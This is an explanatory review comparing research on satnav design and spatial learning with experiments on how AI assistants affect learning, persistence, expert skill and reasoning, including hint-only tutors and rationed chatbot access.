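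Soundscape reached the public as an app that Microsoft designed to help blind people and others with impaired sight learn about their surroundings. By 2021 it was available in seven countries and had guided more than 500,000 trips. Microsoft withdrew the app in 2023 and released its code for others to use. Everyone in Clemenson's experiment could see normally, so the results may not apply to the app's intended users, who can't look around to check which path leads towards the sound.

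Landmarks are harder for a company to supply than distances. A satnav can calculate a distance anywhere, but a useful landmark has to be visible, distinctive, permanent and close to the turn. Somebody also has to update the directions when a shop used as a landmark closes. A landmark outline that never disappears needs a headset or smart glasses, which few drivers or walkers wear. Customers may not ask for these features either, because they can see whether a satnav got them there quickly, but not how much they would have learned about the place with a different one.

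Some designs also make the journey slightly worse. With the wider view, Münzer's students learned more of the campus layout but strayed from the route more often, so a company might reasonably hesitate to sell it. Naming landmarks doesn't seem to have this trade-off.

### Learning a place and keeping the skill

Suppose Ana's satnav tells her to turn left at the bakery, and a week later she can walk to the library without it. She has learned a route, and the experiments give good reason to think that naming the landmark helped. If she moves to another town, she won't know its landmarks, and finding her way will depend on her wayfinding skill, which none of these experiments measured.

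Gramann's drivers repeated the same route in the same direction, so they could succeed just by remembering what to do at each landmark, which is a response strategy. A driver could become very good at this without getting any better at reading a map or planning a detour. When she follows directions that name landmarks, she still makes none of the decisions, so she gets no practice in choosing a route.

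The sound in Clemenson's experiment seems more likely to preserve the skill, because people had to compare paths and choose between them. They also did better when pointing from a spot they had not used before, which requires some knowledge of the layout. But all the tests took place on the same campus, straight after the walk, so they don't show whether a year of following a sound would improve someone's wayfinding or only their ability to follow sounds.

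Gramann and colleagues suggest that people who used a learning-oriented satnav every day might improve their spatial abilities and keep them for longer in old age, but their evidence comes from sessions of about 50 minutes. The experiment with a three-week delay shows that people can remember landmarks for that long, but remembering those landmarks doesn't help them learn new ones.

Learning places more quickly could still protect the skill indirectly. If Ana knows the way to the library after one guided trip, she can turn the satnav off sooner, although she would then practise mostly on familiar routes.

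The evidence that years of satnav use weaken navigation is mixed, so the new designs may also have less of a decline to prevent than their designers assume. Most of these studies compared the new design with an ordinary satnav, or with the same aid minus one feature. Even if people learn more with the new design, these comparisons don't show that they learn as much as they would by using a paper map, or by asking for directions and getting a little lost.

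The year-long trial of giving up turn-by-turn directions could answer both questions if researchers added a third group, who would make all their journeys with a satnav that names landmarks or one that plays a sound from the destination. If this group did better on the final unaided tests than people who had kept their ordinary satnavs, the redesign would have protected or improved the skill itself. If the two groups did equally well, the redesigned satnav might still be useful, but only for getting to know particular places.

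## What happens to reasoning when AI help is taken away?

People who lose AI help partway through a series of problems usually do a little worse on the rest than people who never had it. People who use AI while learning something new usually learn less. Randomised experiments support both findings, though most of them tested people immediately afterwards. As with satnavs, the evidence that long use weakens skills people already have is weaker. Doctors in Poland seemed to get worse at spotting growths in the bowel after they began working with AI, but doctors in Norway did not.

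### Losing the help halfway through

The experiments that come closest to linking the two fields used maps but no AI. Florean, Del Missier and colleagues at the University of Trieste gave students maps of lettered places and asked them to plan the shortest route from a start to a finish through eight of the places, following two rules about the order. This task tests reasoning more than memory or a practised procedure.

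In one online experiment, 167 students planned routes on maps. For some, the first six maps highlighted the places to visit, and half of these students also had arrows showing the rules and a box for notes. The 67 students who lost these aids for the last four maps took about 260 seconds a map, compared with 218 for the 32 who had never had them. The routes of those who lost the aids were on average 18% longer than the shortest one, compared with 14% for those who had never had them, but that difference was not significant (p = .144).

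Missed practice probably doesn't explain all of this. Students who started without aids took about 216 seconds a map on their first six maps. Those who lost the aids were slower than these beginners, even though they had already planned six routes. Florean and colleagues did not test this comparison, but it fits their explanation that an old strategy gets in the way of a new one. When a map highlights the places, people can see a rough route at a glance and then refine it. Without the highlighting, they have to find the places, keep them in mind and plan a stretch at a time. Someone used to the highlighting may waste time still trying to see the route at a glance.

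In an earlier experiment with 137 students, the only aid was a pen for marking the map. Taking the pen away slowed people by about 70 seconds a map, while giving it to people who had worked without one sped them up by only about 30 seconds. Students with good spatial working memory (the ability to hold positions in mind) didn't show this imbalance. Part of the imbalance may have arisen because students who started with the pen had learned to make more use of it.

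The aids did far less than a satnav or a chatbot does, because they showed where the places were but the student still had to plan the route. AI can give the finished answer. Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026) tested the effects of this in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*. In three randomised experiments, American adults, some with access to a GPT-5 assistant beside the page, worked through a set of problems. The assistant already had each problem and its solution, so a participant could type "answer?" and copy the reply. The researchers then removed the assistant without warning, and everyone did three more problems alone.

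| Task (people analysed) | Solved after losing AI | Solved, never had AI | Skipped after losing AI | Skipped, never had AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions (305) | 57% | 74% | 20% | 11% |
| Fractions, improved design (585) | 71% | 77% | 10% | 7% |
| Reading comprehension (168) | 76% | 89% | 8% | 1% |

The first row exaggerates the harm. Liu and colleagues excluded anyone who solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems, but weak participants with AI could pass by copying answers. This rule removed 43 of the 163 people without AI and only six of the 191 with it. In the second experiment, they screened everyone with an unaided test beforehand, and the gap shrank from 17 percentage points to six. The difference in skipping was no longer significant. The gap was 13 points in reading comprehension, which is a better test of reasoning than fractions because fractions mostly require a procedure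 learned at school.

People who copied answers had less practice just before the test, which is a small failure to learn rather than skill decay, since nobody forgets how to add fractions in ten minutes. Liu and colleagues also think that fast answers change how long people think a problem should take, so working alone feels like more effort than before. That may well be right, but the participants had little reason to persist, because they earned the same whatever they answered and had been told that mistakes carried no penalty. Some may also have been annoyed to lose a tool that had been doing the work.

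How people used the assistant seems to have mattered. In the second experiment, 61% of those given AI said they had mainly asked for answers, and they solved 65% of the final problems. Those who had asked for hints or explanations solved 76%, about the same as people not given AI. However, people chose how to use it. The few who said they hadn't used it solved 89%, well above the people not given AI, so they were probably better at fractions or more determined from the start.

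### Learning something new with an assistant

Having people learn an unfamiliar tool with and without AI is the closest match to sending them round an unfamiliar town with and without a satnav. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) did this with 52 software developers who had never used Trio, a library (a package of ready-made code) that helps programs written in Python do several things at once. The developers had up to 35 minutes for two tasks, and a random half had a chat assistant that could write correct code for both. Everyone then took a quiz without AI.

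The developers with the assistant scored about four points lower on the 27-point quiz, which Shen and Tamkin report as a 17% gap. The difference was 0.74 standard deviations, so the average developer without AI did better than about three in four of those with it. This effect is roughly twice the pooled effect of satnavs on knowledge of a place. But with only 52 people in the study, the true difference could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.2 to 1.3 standard deviations.

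The quiz covered concepts, reading code and finding errors, so it tested both memory for new ideas and the ability to reason with them. It didn't include writing code. The gap was widest on finding errors. Developers without AI had run into more errors during the tasks and had to fix them alone, much as Ana learns her way around by getting lost and working out where she went wrong.

The developers with AI weren't significantly faster on average, although all of them finished both tasks and four of the 26 without AI did not. Shen and Tamkin watched the screen recordings to see how the developers spent their time, and sorted the AI users into six patterns.

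| How they used the assistant | People | Average time | Average quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 19.5 min | 39% |
| Asked questions at first, then had it write the code | 4 | 22 min | 35% |
| Had it find and fix errors repeatedly | 4 | 31 min | 24% |
| Asked only about concepts and wrote the code themselves | 7 | 22 min | 65% |
| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 24 min | 68% |
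| Had it write the code, then asked questions to understand it | 2 | 24 min | 86% |

The people who asked the AI only about concepts were nearly as quick as those who had it do all the work, and they scored far higher. But the groups were tiny, and people weren't assigned to them. Developers who ask why the code works may learn more anyway, so the table suggests which habits to test but doesn't show that adopting them would help.

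Shen and Tamkin also asked participants to work as fast as possible for a flat fee, which may have encouraged them to delegate. Tamkin works at Anthropic, and Shen did the research on a fellowship there. The company sells AI coding assistants, so the finding at least runs against its commercial interest.

Developers also need to understand code they have already produced. In *The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development*, Julian Oertel, Jil Klünder and Regina Hebig asked 35 students, academics and professional developers to write one short piece of Java code alone and another with a chatbot, and only to read the description of a third task. The researchers then planted errors in all the code, including a ready-made solution to the third task, and asked the participants to find them. The participants didn't know in advance that they would have to do this.

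Participants found 88.5% of the errors in code they had written themselves, 80% in code they had produced with the chatbot and 67% in code they had never seen. After adjusting for experience and the particular task, the researchers estimated that each error took about 33 seconds to find in participants' own code, 42 seconds in code produced with the chatbot and 87 seconds in unfamiliar code. The difference in time between the first two was only just significant (p = .043). Because each person worked in all three ways, differences in ability between groups can't explain the result.

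Finding errors depends mainly on reasoning, but memory helped. People said they had remembered the original code for 59% of the errors they found in their own work and 34% of those they found in the chatbot's. Producing code with a chatbot taught them more than not producing it at all, just as people following a satnav still learn something about the streets.

Writing the code took about 25 minutes alone and 15 with the chatbot, while looking for errors took only 30 seconds longer in the chatbot's code. A developer would have to return to such code many times before poorer understanding used up the ten minutes saved. But each task was a single short method (a named block of code), and several participants expected the gap in understanding to grow with the size of the project.

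Oertel and colleagues list two smaller experiments in which AI did not clearly change how well developers understood code. With only 15 and 21 participants, these experiments could have detected only a very large effect. In another experiment, with 54 students, those who built a website with a coding agent (a program that carries out whole tasks by itself) scored much lower on questions about their own code than those who used a chatbot. This fits the idea that people learn less when the tool does more. Shen and Tamkin predicted something similar, reasoning that people who use an agent don't even need to spend time composing questions.

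Outside programming, people usually gain nothing lasting from AI help. Shen and Tamkin cite an experiment by Wu and colleagues in which AI improved people's emails, performance reviews and similar writing, but the improvement disappeared when they next worked alone. In research by Wiles and colleagues, consultants without technical training could do data science with AI, but not after it was taken away. Neither finding shows that people ended up worse off than if they had never used AI.

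People who learn facts through AI may also make less use of them. PsyPost describes experiments in which participants got the same core facts either from AI summaries or by searching the web. Those who read the summaries put in less effort and then wrote shorter, less factual advice. Since the core facts were the same, the difference probably arose because the AI had done the work of finding and combining them.

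### Does the effect last?

Most of these experiments took place in one sitting, and Liu and colleagues say they don't know whether the harm persists for hours or days. They cite a 2025 trial by André Barcaui in which undergraduates who had used ChatGPT for their coursework did worse on a later test of their memory of the material. The satnav research mostly lacks this kind of evidence that a failure to learn outlasts the session. Liu and colleagues also cite a school trial of mathematical problem-solving by Hamsa Bastani's group, in which students who had practised with GPT-4 did worse on an exam without it, but that exam came at the end of the same class session.

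Neither trial shows that AI weakens reasoning in general, because a student who has retained less of a course might reason as well as ever about something else. To test for a general loss, researchers would have to assign people to use AI or avoid it for many months and then give them new kinds of problem. *Your Brain, Outsourced* (2026), a feature in the Indian science magazine Shaastra, quotes Evan Risko as saying that there is "limited work on repeated cognitive offloading". Neuroscientist Arpan Banerjee adds that, even for calculators or spell-checkers, nobody has managed a long experiment on how the brain changes.

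Keeping people away from AI would be hard. In Shen and Tamkin's first pilot study, about 35% of the people supposed to work without AI used it anyway, as did about 25% in a second pilot with stricter warnings. The researchers solved the problem by recording participants' screens, which nobody could do for a year of ordinary life.

Data from everyday practice can't settle the question either. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026), a study of how people build elite skills, found that cohorts practised in different styles, and it ruled out some explanations, such as differences in existing skill. It says this doesn't show that AI caused the difference, and it relies on Shen and Tamkin's experiment for causal evidence.

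The large meta-analyses concern older tools, and their results are more reassuring. According to Margondai and colleagues, two of them, covering 79 and 54 classroom studies, found that using calculators improved students' mathematical skills. But those students were presumably still being taught mathematics, and a calculator does only the arithmetic, so they still had to decide what to multiply. A chatbot can make that decision too. Margondai and colleagues mention this difference but call it a hypothesis.

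Studies have repeatedly failed to replicate parts of a famous finding about the internet, that people remember less when they expect to be able to look something up. The AI experiments are mostly small and new, so some of their results may also fail to replicate.

### Experts who work with AI

Skill decay needs a different kind of study, one of people who already have the skill. The best-known example is a 2025 study of colonoscopy by Krzysztof Budzyń, Marcin Romańczyk and colleagues in Poland. In a colonoscopy, a doctor uses a camera to search the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI can mark suspicious spots on the screen as the doctor looks. The usual measure of a doctor's skill is the share of examinations that find at least one adenoma.

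*Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes a study of colonoscopies done without AI at four centres that had introduced it for some of their procedures. The 19 doctors, who had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, found adenomas in 28.4% of 795 examinations in the three months before AI was introduced and in 22.4% of 648 in the three months after. The difference was six percentage points, with a confidence interval from 1.6 to 10.5. Budzyń and Romańczyk told GI & Hepatology News, in an article carried by The Hospitalist, that the drop "points to a genuine change in behavior".

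The study compared different patients at different times and had no comparison group of doctors who never received AI. *Augmentation or erosion?* lists seasonal variation, longer trends and changes in the mix of patients as other possible explanations. After AI was introduced, doctors did only some of their examinations without it, so it also matters which patients had those examinations. Margondai and colleagues report that the patients before and after the introduction differed in ways that affect how often doctors find adenomas. Two other measures, the number of adenomas per examination and the detection of advanced growths, did not fall significantly.

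Shaastra reports another figure that is hard to explain by lost skill alone. With AI, the doctors found adenomas in about 25% of examinations, a lower rate than before they started using it. Either the AI didn't help them, or the later patients had fewer adenomas to find. In Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, advised caution about concluding that AI alone was responsible. The HMP Global Learning Network quotes the researchers as saying that continuous exposure to AI "might reduce" detection.

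A Norwegian trial followed the same doctors for longer and found no decline. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) analysed 5,013 examinations by 13 doctors between 2021 and 2025. Each doctor worked without AI, then with it, then without it again. The table shows how often they found at least one polyp (a growth on the bowel wall) of 5 mm or more.

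| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

After adjustment for patients' age, sex and reason for the examination, neither group did significantly better or worse at the end than at the start. Six of the 13 doctors got worse, five improved and two stayed the same, about what chance would produce. The experienced doctors' odds of finding a polyp afterwards were 0.93 times what they had been before (interval 0.76 to 1.12), compared with 0.69 times in Poland. The Norwegian result therefore makes a decline as large as the Polish one unlikely, but does not rule out a smaller one.

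The two studies may not conflict. The Polish doctors were still using AI for other patients when the researchers measured their unaided work, while the Norwegians had stopped using it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any decline may be temporary and disappear once the AI is gone. If so, the Polish doctors lost something closer to vigilance than to skill. An eye-tracking study that Pedersen and colleagues cite gives this some support, because it found that doctors' eyes travelled less when the AI was on.

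The Norwegian trial is a weaker test of skill decay than it looks, however. AI didn't help the experienced doctors find more polyps, so they may have relied on it too little to lose any skill. The trial also can't rule out that AI held back learning, because the inexperienced doctors had about a year and a half more experience by the end and might have improved more without AI. A three-year study by Okumura and colleagues found no decline in unaided detection after AI was introduced, but it also couldn't separate the effect of AI from that of growing experience.

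Spotting a polyp is a visual skill that these doctors have practised thousands of times, and it involves little deliberate reasoning. Research on pilots suggests that reasoning may be more easily lost than a practised skill like this. Casner and colleagues (2014), cited by Margondai and colleagues, found that pilots used to automation had kept most of their manual flying skills but had become worse at keeping track of the situation, diagnosing failures and deciding what to do next.

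### Surveys of critical thinking

Two much-cited studies that appear to show AI weakening people's judgement at work and in daily life did not test what happens when people lose the AI. Hao-Ping Lee and colleagues (2025) surveyed 319 people who use generative AI in their jobs and collected 936 examples of that use. According to Margondai and colleagues' summary, people who were more confident in the AI reported doing less critical thinking. Michael Gerlich (2025) found that people who used AI tools more did worse on measures of critical thinking, especially the youngest, and that cognitive offloading statistically accounted for part of the link.

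Lee's evidence is people's own account of how hard they thought, which doesn't measure how well they reasoned. Thinking less about an AI's answer can also be sensible. In the interviews for *The Comprehension Gap*, 11 of 33 developers said they were happier to hand over work that was simple, unimportant or easy to check. Someone who is confident in an AI because it formats tables reliably has no reason to examine every table closely.

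Gerlich's result is a correlation, and as with satnavs, the causes could run in either direction. People who find critical thinking difficult may turn to AI more. Younger people have also had less time to develop the skill, as in the navigation survey. Choudhuri and colleagues surveyed 299 science and engineering students and found that routine users of AI reported less reflection, but this is also a correlation. Gloria Mark, a psychologist who studies attention, told Shaastra that three solid studies suggest critical thinking is weakening as reliance on AI grows, but cautioned that they are correlational.

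### Do people notice what AI costs them?

People misjudge how much time AI saves them, at least on small tasks. In *Cognitive offloading and the speedup illusion in human-AI interaction*, Yu, Cheng and colleagues (2026) gave 1,237 American adults 24 everyday tasks, such as naming ten Olympic medallists or summarising an article. Some only predicted how long the tasks would take, and others did them, alone or with a chatbot.

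Tasks took about as long with the chatbot as without it, although people had expected AI to save more than a minute per task on average. Their predictions for working alone were accurate, but tasks with AI took almost a minute longer than predicted. The chatbot did save about 26 seconds on the harder tasks. People spent much of their time writing the request and reading the reply, while the chatbot needed only about three seconds.

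People rated their effort about 0.6 of a point lower on a seven-point scale when they used AI, and Yu and colleagues suspect that they mistake saved effort for saved time. The people who most disliked thinking hard expected the largest savings. Yu and colleagues used GPT-4o, an older model, and compared only answers that were good enough. AI may save time on longer work with better tools, as it did for Oertel's developers. In a 2025 experiment by Becker and colleagues, AI slowed programmers down by 19% when they had expected to speed up, but that result may also be out of date.

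Yu and colleagues did not take the chatbot away, so their results don't show whether people notice that they are learning less. Other evidence on this is mixed. After writing code alone and with a chatbot, 18 of the 33 developers Oertel interviewed rated their understanding of the two pieces the same. But once they knew what the experiment was about, all 33 agreed that they generally understand AI-generated code less well than their own.

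Shen and Tamkin's developers seem to have noticed too, because those with AI reported learning less than those without. Trying to learn may have helped them notice, since someone who only wants to finish a job has less reason to ask what they have learned. In *Doom Researching* (2026), a conceptual paper with no data, Santosh Premi Adhikari describes his own experience of this. While writing a thesis, he spent hours questioning chatbots and felt he had done a lot of research, but found that he couldn't explain much of it unaided. He cites experiments in which people who had searched the internet overrated their own knowledge, though Florean and colleagues caution that such findings have not always replicated.

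The loss becomes more obvious when the help stops. Once the aids were gone, Florean's students rated the maps as harder and more tiring than did students who had never had them. Liu and colleagues argue that people need to work alone to learn what they can do, so someone who always has AI available may have a poor idea of how well they would do without it.

People may choose better when to use help if they practise judging their own ability. In a 2026 study by Sam Gilbert and a colleague, described in Shaastra, people could either rely on memory for a larger reward or set reminders for a smaller one. Many set too many reminders or too few, but they chose better after predicting their own scores and seeing the results. The study used a memory task with simple reminders, and nobody seems to have tried the same training with AI. A programmer could do something similar by guessing how well she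 would do on a problem without the assistant, then trying to solve it alone.

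## Do similar design changes protect learning with AI?

Some do, at least when people are tested the same day. AI tools that give hints instead of answers, or that stay locked until people have tried a problem, can prevent most of the learning loss that comes with an unrestricted chatbot. But people who practised with these tools have mostly done no better unaided than people who practised without AI, and few researchers have tested people again after a week or more.

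Each kind of satnav redesign has a rough counterpart in AI. A satnav that names a landmark adds information to its instruction, as an AI does when it explains its answer. A satnav that plays a sound from the direction of the destination lets the walker choose the turns, much as an AI tutor that only gives hints lets the student work out the solution. Where a satnav might quiz drivers or fade out its directions, an AI tool can ask for the user's own attempt or limit its help.

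### Hints or answers in a maths class

*Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024; published in a journal in 2025) reports a trial of AI tutors for maths at a Turkish high school in the autumn of 2023. Nearly a thousand students in about fifty classes took part. The researchers assigned each class to a plain chatbot, a tutor that gave hints, or no AI. Both AI tools ran on GPT-4 and looked the same on the screen.

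According to *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, an earlier version of the paper, each class had four 90-minute sessions, which covered about 15% of the term's maths. A teacher reviewed a topic the class had already met, and students then worked through practice problems. The classes without AI had their textbooks and notes. Finally, everyone put away their laptops and books and sat an exam in which each question closely resembled a practice problem. The practice and the exam both counted towards students' grades, so students had a reason to try hard in the exam but also to copy answers during practice.

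The two tools differed in their prompts, the instructions the model received before the student typed anything. The plain chatbot's prompt contained the problem and an instruction to help the student solve it. The hint tutor's prompt also contained the correct solution and a list of common mistakes, both written by teachers. Its instructions were never to give the full solution and, if a student hadn't shown any work, to ask for it before helping.

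For example, one problem asked for the line through the point (-2, 3) parallel to 2x - 3y + 5 = 0. A student who asked the plain chatbot for the answer would usually get the whole solution. The hint tutor would ask how far she had got, and might start by asking what she knew about the slopes of parallel lines. If she thought the slope was 2 (it is two-thirds), the tutor would point out that she had misread the equation.

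The table shows average scores as a percentage of full marks, adjusted for students' earlier grades and other differences.

| Help during practice | Practice score | Exam score, no help |
|---|---|---|
| Textbooks and notes | 28% | 32% |
| Plain chatbot | 42% | 27% |
| Hint tutor | 65% | 32% |

Students with the plain chatbot did 48% better in practice than students without AI, but 17% worse in the exam. The exam gap was about a fifth of a standard deviation, roughly half the pooled effect of satnavs on knowledge of a place. Students with the hint tutor scored more than twice as high in practice as students without AI and about the same in the exam, though the true exam difference could plausibly be anywhere from about three points worse to two points better. The hints therefore prevented most or all of the harm, but students learned no more with an expensive tutor than with their textbooks.

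The trial can't fully show why the hint tutor was safer, because it both had the correct solutions and withheld them from students. When Bastani and colleagues asked the plain chatbot for the answer to each of the 57 practice problems ten times, it was right only 51% of the time. But they think the harm came from copying. If the chatbot's faulty reasoning had misled students, they should have done worse on the exam questions that matched the problems it most often got wrong, and the researchers found no sign of this. Most students with the plain chatbot asked for answers, while those with the hint tutor increasingly tried the problems themselves and asked for help. Today's models make far fewer mistakes in school maths, so copying from a plain chatbot would now raise practice scores even more.

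The students judged their own learning poorly. Those with the plain chatbot didn't think they had learned less, and those with the hint tutor thought they had done better in the exam when they hadn't. A school that asked its students which tutor taught them more would therefore learn little from their answers.

Liu and colleagues found that people did worse after losing an AI assistant, and they argue that surface-level changes can't make AI protect people's long-term abilities. The hint tutor is evidence against this, because it differed from the plain chatbot only in its prompt. But teachers had to write out the solution and common mistakes for every problem, which nobody can do for everything students might ask a general chatbot.

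Other trials of guided AI have had mixed results. *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (2026), a review of trials, describes one in which guided use raised unaided test scores by 0.86 of a standard deviation and unguided use raised them by only 0.09. In another, students with guided access scored 0.12 of a standard deviation lower than students without AI, and those with unrestricted access scored 0.04 higher, but neither difference was reliable. The students with AI in that trial also attempted fewer practice questions, which limited how much guidance could help them.

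### Explaining the answer

Explanations are the closest AI counterpart to naming a landmark. Kumar, Rothschild and colleagues (2025) tested them in *Math Education With Large Language Models*. About 1,200 people practised maths problems, and some saw the answer before trying each problem while others tried it first. The answer came either alone or with an explanation from a language model.

According to *LLMs4All* (2025), a review of language models in academic fields, people who read explanations did better on later test questions than people who saw only answers. Those who had tried the problems first gained the most. Among people who saw the answer first and then an explanation, scores fell from 85-90% during practice to 50-60% on the test, so doing well with the answer in view is weak evidence of learning.

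This resembles the result for landmarks, except that a student can copy an answer and skip the explanation, while a driver can hardly avoid hearing "at the concert hall". Bastani's plain chatbot usually gave full solutions with the steps, and its users still did worse in the exam.

*LLMs4All* also can't show how explanations compare with ordinary study, because everyone in the experiment received at least the answers. *ChatGPT-generated help produces learning gains equivalent to human tutor-authored help* doesn't make that comparison either. It tested 274 people on four areas of maths, and found that ChatGPT's help was not significantly better or worse than help written by human tutors. People with ChatGPT's help improved by 17%, compared with 1.85% for those with no help. So explanations were better than no help, but Bastani's comparison group had textbooks, notes and a teacher who had just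 gone over the topic.

*Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (Fan, 2026) describes an experiment by Contractor and Reyes with 211 people, in which access to an assistant raised unaided test scores by 0.27 of a standard deviation. Most of the gain remained a week later. It was concentrated among people who asked the assistant to explain concepts, while those who had it write text for them lost their gains once they no longer had access. As with Shen and Tamkin's developers, people chose how to use the AI, so those who asked for explanations may have been keener to learn. But access was randomly assigned, so the overall gain shows that an ordinary assistant can help people learn without any redesign.

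Unrestricted AI doesn't always harm learning. *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* describes a trial in which 69 novice programmers aged 10 to 17 had ten training sessions, and some of the programmers used an AI that wrote code. The AI users did far better during training and no better or worse on a test straight afterwards. A week later they may have been slightly ahead. Redesigns are therefore most useful where unrestricted AI does harm.

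### Making people try first

If trying a problem before seeing help is good for learning, an AI tool could require it. *Access Timing as Scaffolding* tested software that decided when to unlock a chatbot. 105 university students read three short texts about social media and self-image and answered questions on each. Some could use the chatbot throughout, some had no chatbot, and the rest could use it only when the software unlocked it. Researchers had trained the software on simulated students, rewarding it for withholding the chatbot until a student had struggled.

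The students then played a group drawing game, to clear their short-term memory, before answering nine similar questions without AI. The researchers later excluded one question because it contained an error. On the other eight, students with rationed access averaged 5.11 correct answers, compared with 4.03 for those with constant access and 5.25 for those with no AI. Students with rationed access were also better than those with constant access at judging which of their answers were right.

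According to the paper's abstract, timed access worked better than both unrestricted use and a complete ban, but the test scores support only the first comparison. Students with timed access made fewer mistakes and worked slightly faster during the learning tasks than students under the ban, but both differences disappeared once the researchers adjusted for gender. Students with timed access made only about 2.5 requests each, compared with 11 for those with constant access, and 43% of those with timed access never used the chatbot. The timed group may have done well because they used AI less, rather than because of the timing.

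The gap is also less certain because there were only nine workshops, and everyone in a workshop had the same kind of access. If one or two groups happened to be more attentive, the result could look like an effect of the software.

Students with rationed access were the most positive about their version, and several said that failing first had helped them. But one admitted being tempted to give wrong answers on purpose to unlock the AI. The study lasted less than an hour for most people, and over a school year many students would probably discover the same trick.

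Zhi, Kumar and Lee (2026), in *Investigating the Effects of LLM Use on Critical Thinking Under Time Constraints*, used a fixed timetable for chatbot access instead, which participants could not get around. They asked 393 American adults to imagine being city councillors deciding whether to accept a settlement from a company that had contaminated the local water. Participants had either 10 or 30 minutes to decide and write an essay defending their decision, using seven documents of varying reliability. They could ask a chatbot questions about the documents for the first third of that time, the last third, all of it, or none of it.

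The researchers scored the essays mainly by counting valid arguments, references to the documents and judgements of their reliability. Afterwards, they asked participants to summarise, without the chatbot, as many of the seven documents as they could remember.

| Chatbot available | Essay score, 10 minutes | Essay score, 30 minutes | Documents recalled, 30 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| First third | 3.80 | 4.51 | 2.23 |
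| Throughout | 3.49 | 4.71 | 2.03 |
| Last third | 1.86 | 5.77 | 2.56 |
| Never | 2.75 | 5.76 | 2.99 |

When people had 30 minutes, those who began without the chatbot tended to write better essays, although no pair of groups differed significantly. When people had 10 minutes, those who had to wait for the chatbot wrote the worst essays, and 38% of them couldn't make good use of it in the time left. So someone with only ten minutes is better off using AI from the start.

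The essays of people who had the chatbot reflect its help, at least in part. Only the memory test measured what people could do without it. On that test, people with constant access scored significantly lower than people with no access, and people with late access scored in between. The timing of access seems to have mattered as well as the amount, because people with early and late access both worked alone for 20 minutes, and those who worked alone first wrote better essays.

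People who had 30 minutes and got the chatbot at the end also wrote less one-sided essays than people who never had it, and made about as many arguments. Eight of the 48 had argued only against the settlement, then added arguments for it once they got the chatbot.

### Designs that asked for thought and got little

A longer test of a similar idea was less encouraging. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026) reports a trial in which 552 American adults practised judging ten health claims. Some saw the AI's answer first, some the evidence first, and others practised with sources. The AI designs also differed in whether people committed to a judgement before seeing the answer. About eight days later, 474 of them judged 16 new claims without an AI answer, using cards that summarised the evidence.

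People who had seen the evidence first did no better than those who had seen the answer first. Their odds of judging a claim correctly were 0.79 times as high (interval 0.62 to 1.00), so if anything they did slightly worse. The test was harder than Bastani's exam because it came a week later and used claims people had not practised. The trial had no group that skipped the practice, so we can't tell whether any of the designs taught people anything.

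Asking people to reflect can fail even while they have access to the AI. Fan describes a semester-long trial by Alsaiari and colleagues, in which 329 students received different kinds of AI feedback on their work. Students who were told what to change had about three times the odds of revising their work as students who received only prompts to reflect. Combining the two worked best. Students can revise without learning, but a prompt they ignore is unlikely to teach them anything. Novices may need to know what is wrong before they can usefully think about it.

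AI seems to protect learning better when it responds to work people have already done. Fan also describes a trial by a different Kumar and colleagues, in which 968 people practised communicating with empathy while an AI assessed and guided them. They improved by almost a standard deviation on most measures. Chess players have practised in this way for much longer. According to *When the Scaffold Stays On*, training with chess computers raised players' ratings by roughly 11 points a year. The computer played as the opponent, so players still chose all their own moves, and they could not use it in contests.

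The navigation equivalent would be a satnav that let Ana find her own way to the library and told her afterwards which turns had slowed her down. It would be useless to someone in a hurry, but she would get all the practice.

### Should an AI tutor work like a compass?

*The GPS for Thinking* proposes that AI tutors should work like a compass rather than a satnav. A compass shows travellers which way they are facing but leaves the route to them. The paper recommends that an AI ask students for a plan before helping, delay its feedback and reduce it as they improve, and make them pause to reflect after each task. It also recommends that the AI show its own reasoning so that students can compare it with theirs, and ask how confident they are before revealing an answer.

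The trials support parts of the proposal. Kumar's participants learned most when they tried first, and rationing the chatbot worked better than leaving it on. The other recommendations have weaker support. Alsaiari's students often did not act on prompts to reflect, and Bastani's plain chatbot showed its working to students who mostly wanted the answer. None of these trials gradually reduced the help over several weeks as students improved, although that is the part of the proposal most likely to matter for lasting skill. According to the proposal, nobody has tested the five recommendations together.

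The paper's literature review also describes the harm from Bastani's plain chatbot but omits the hint tutor, which is the best evidence for the paper's argument. Its account of satnavs is weaker still, because it says that some cities have redesigned navigation displays in ways that keep the hippocampus engaged but names no city and cites no brain scan.

The hint tutor had the correct solution, checked each step and corrected mistakes, so it was more like a passenger who knows the town and speaks up when the driver goes wrong than like a compass. A student who has no idea how to begin a problem may get little from a tool that only points her in the right direction.

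*The GPS for Thinking* accepts that people may dislike an AI that holds back answers. In Bastani's trial, students spent 13% longer with the hint tutor than with the plain chatbot, but they had no alternative, because a teacher and another member of staff watched each class to make sure nobody opened another website. At home, a student who wants an answer and gets a hint can ask a different chatbot. Schools can prevent this during supervised lessons, but a tutor's makers can't prevent it while unrestricted chatbots are free.

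Researchers will also need larger trials to get better evidence. Fan cites a review of 56 studies in which the designs that left people most in control had the best learning outcomes, but only 21% of the studies had enough participants to meet a minimum standard.

The table pairs each navigation design with its closest AI counterpart. The pairings are loose, and the tests differ too much to compare effect sizes directly.

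| Navigation design | AI counterpart | Unaided effect in navigation | Unaided effect with AI | When tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naming a landmark at each turn | Explaining the answer | Half as many errors, or fewer, as with standard directions | Better test scores than with answers alone | Navigation: same session, with a smaller benefit to memory after three weeks. AI: after the practice problems |
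| Sound from the destination | Hints without the solution | Newcomers pointed about twice as accurately as with spoken turns | Same exam score as without AI; a plain chatbot lowered it by 17% | Both: straight afterwards |
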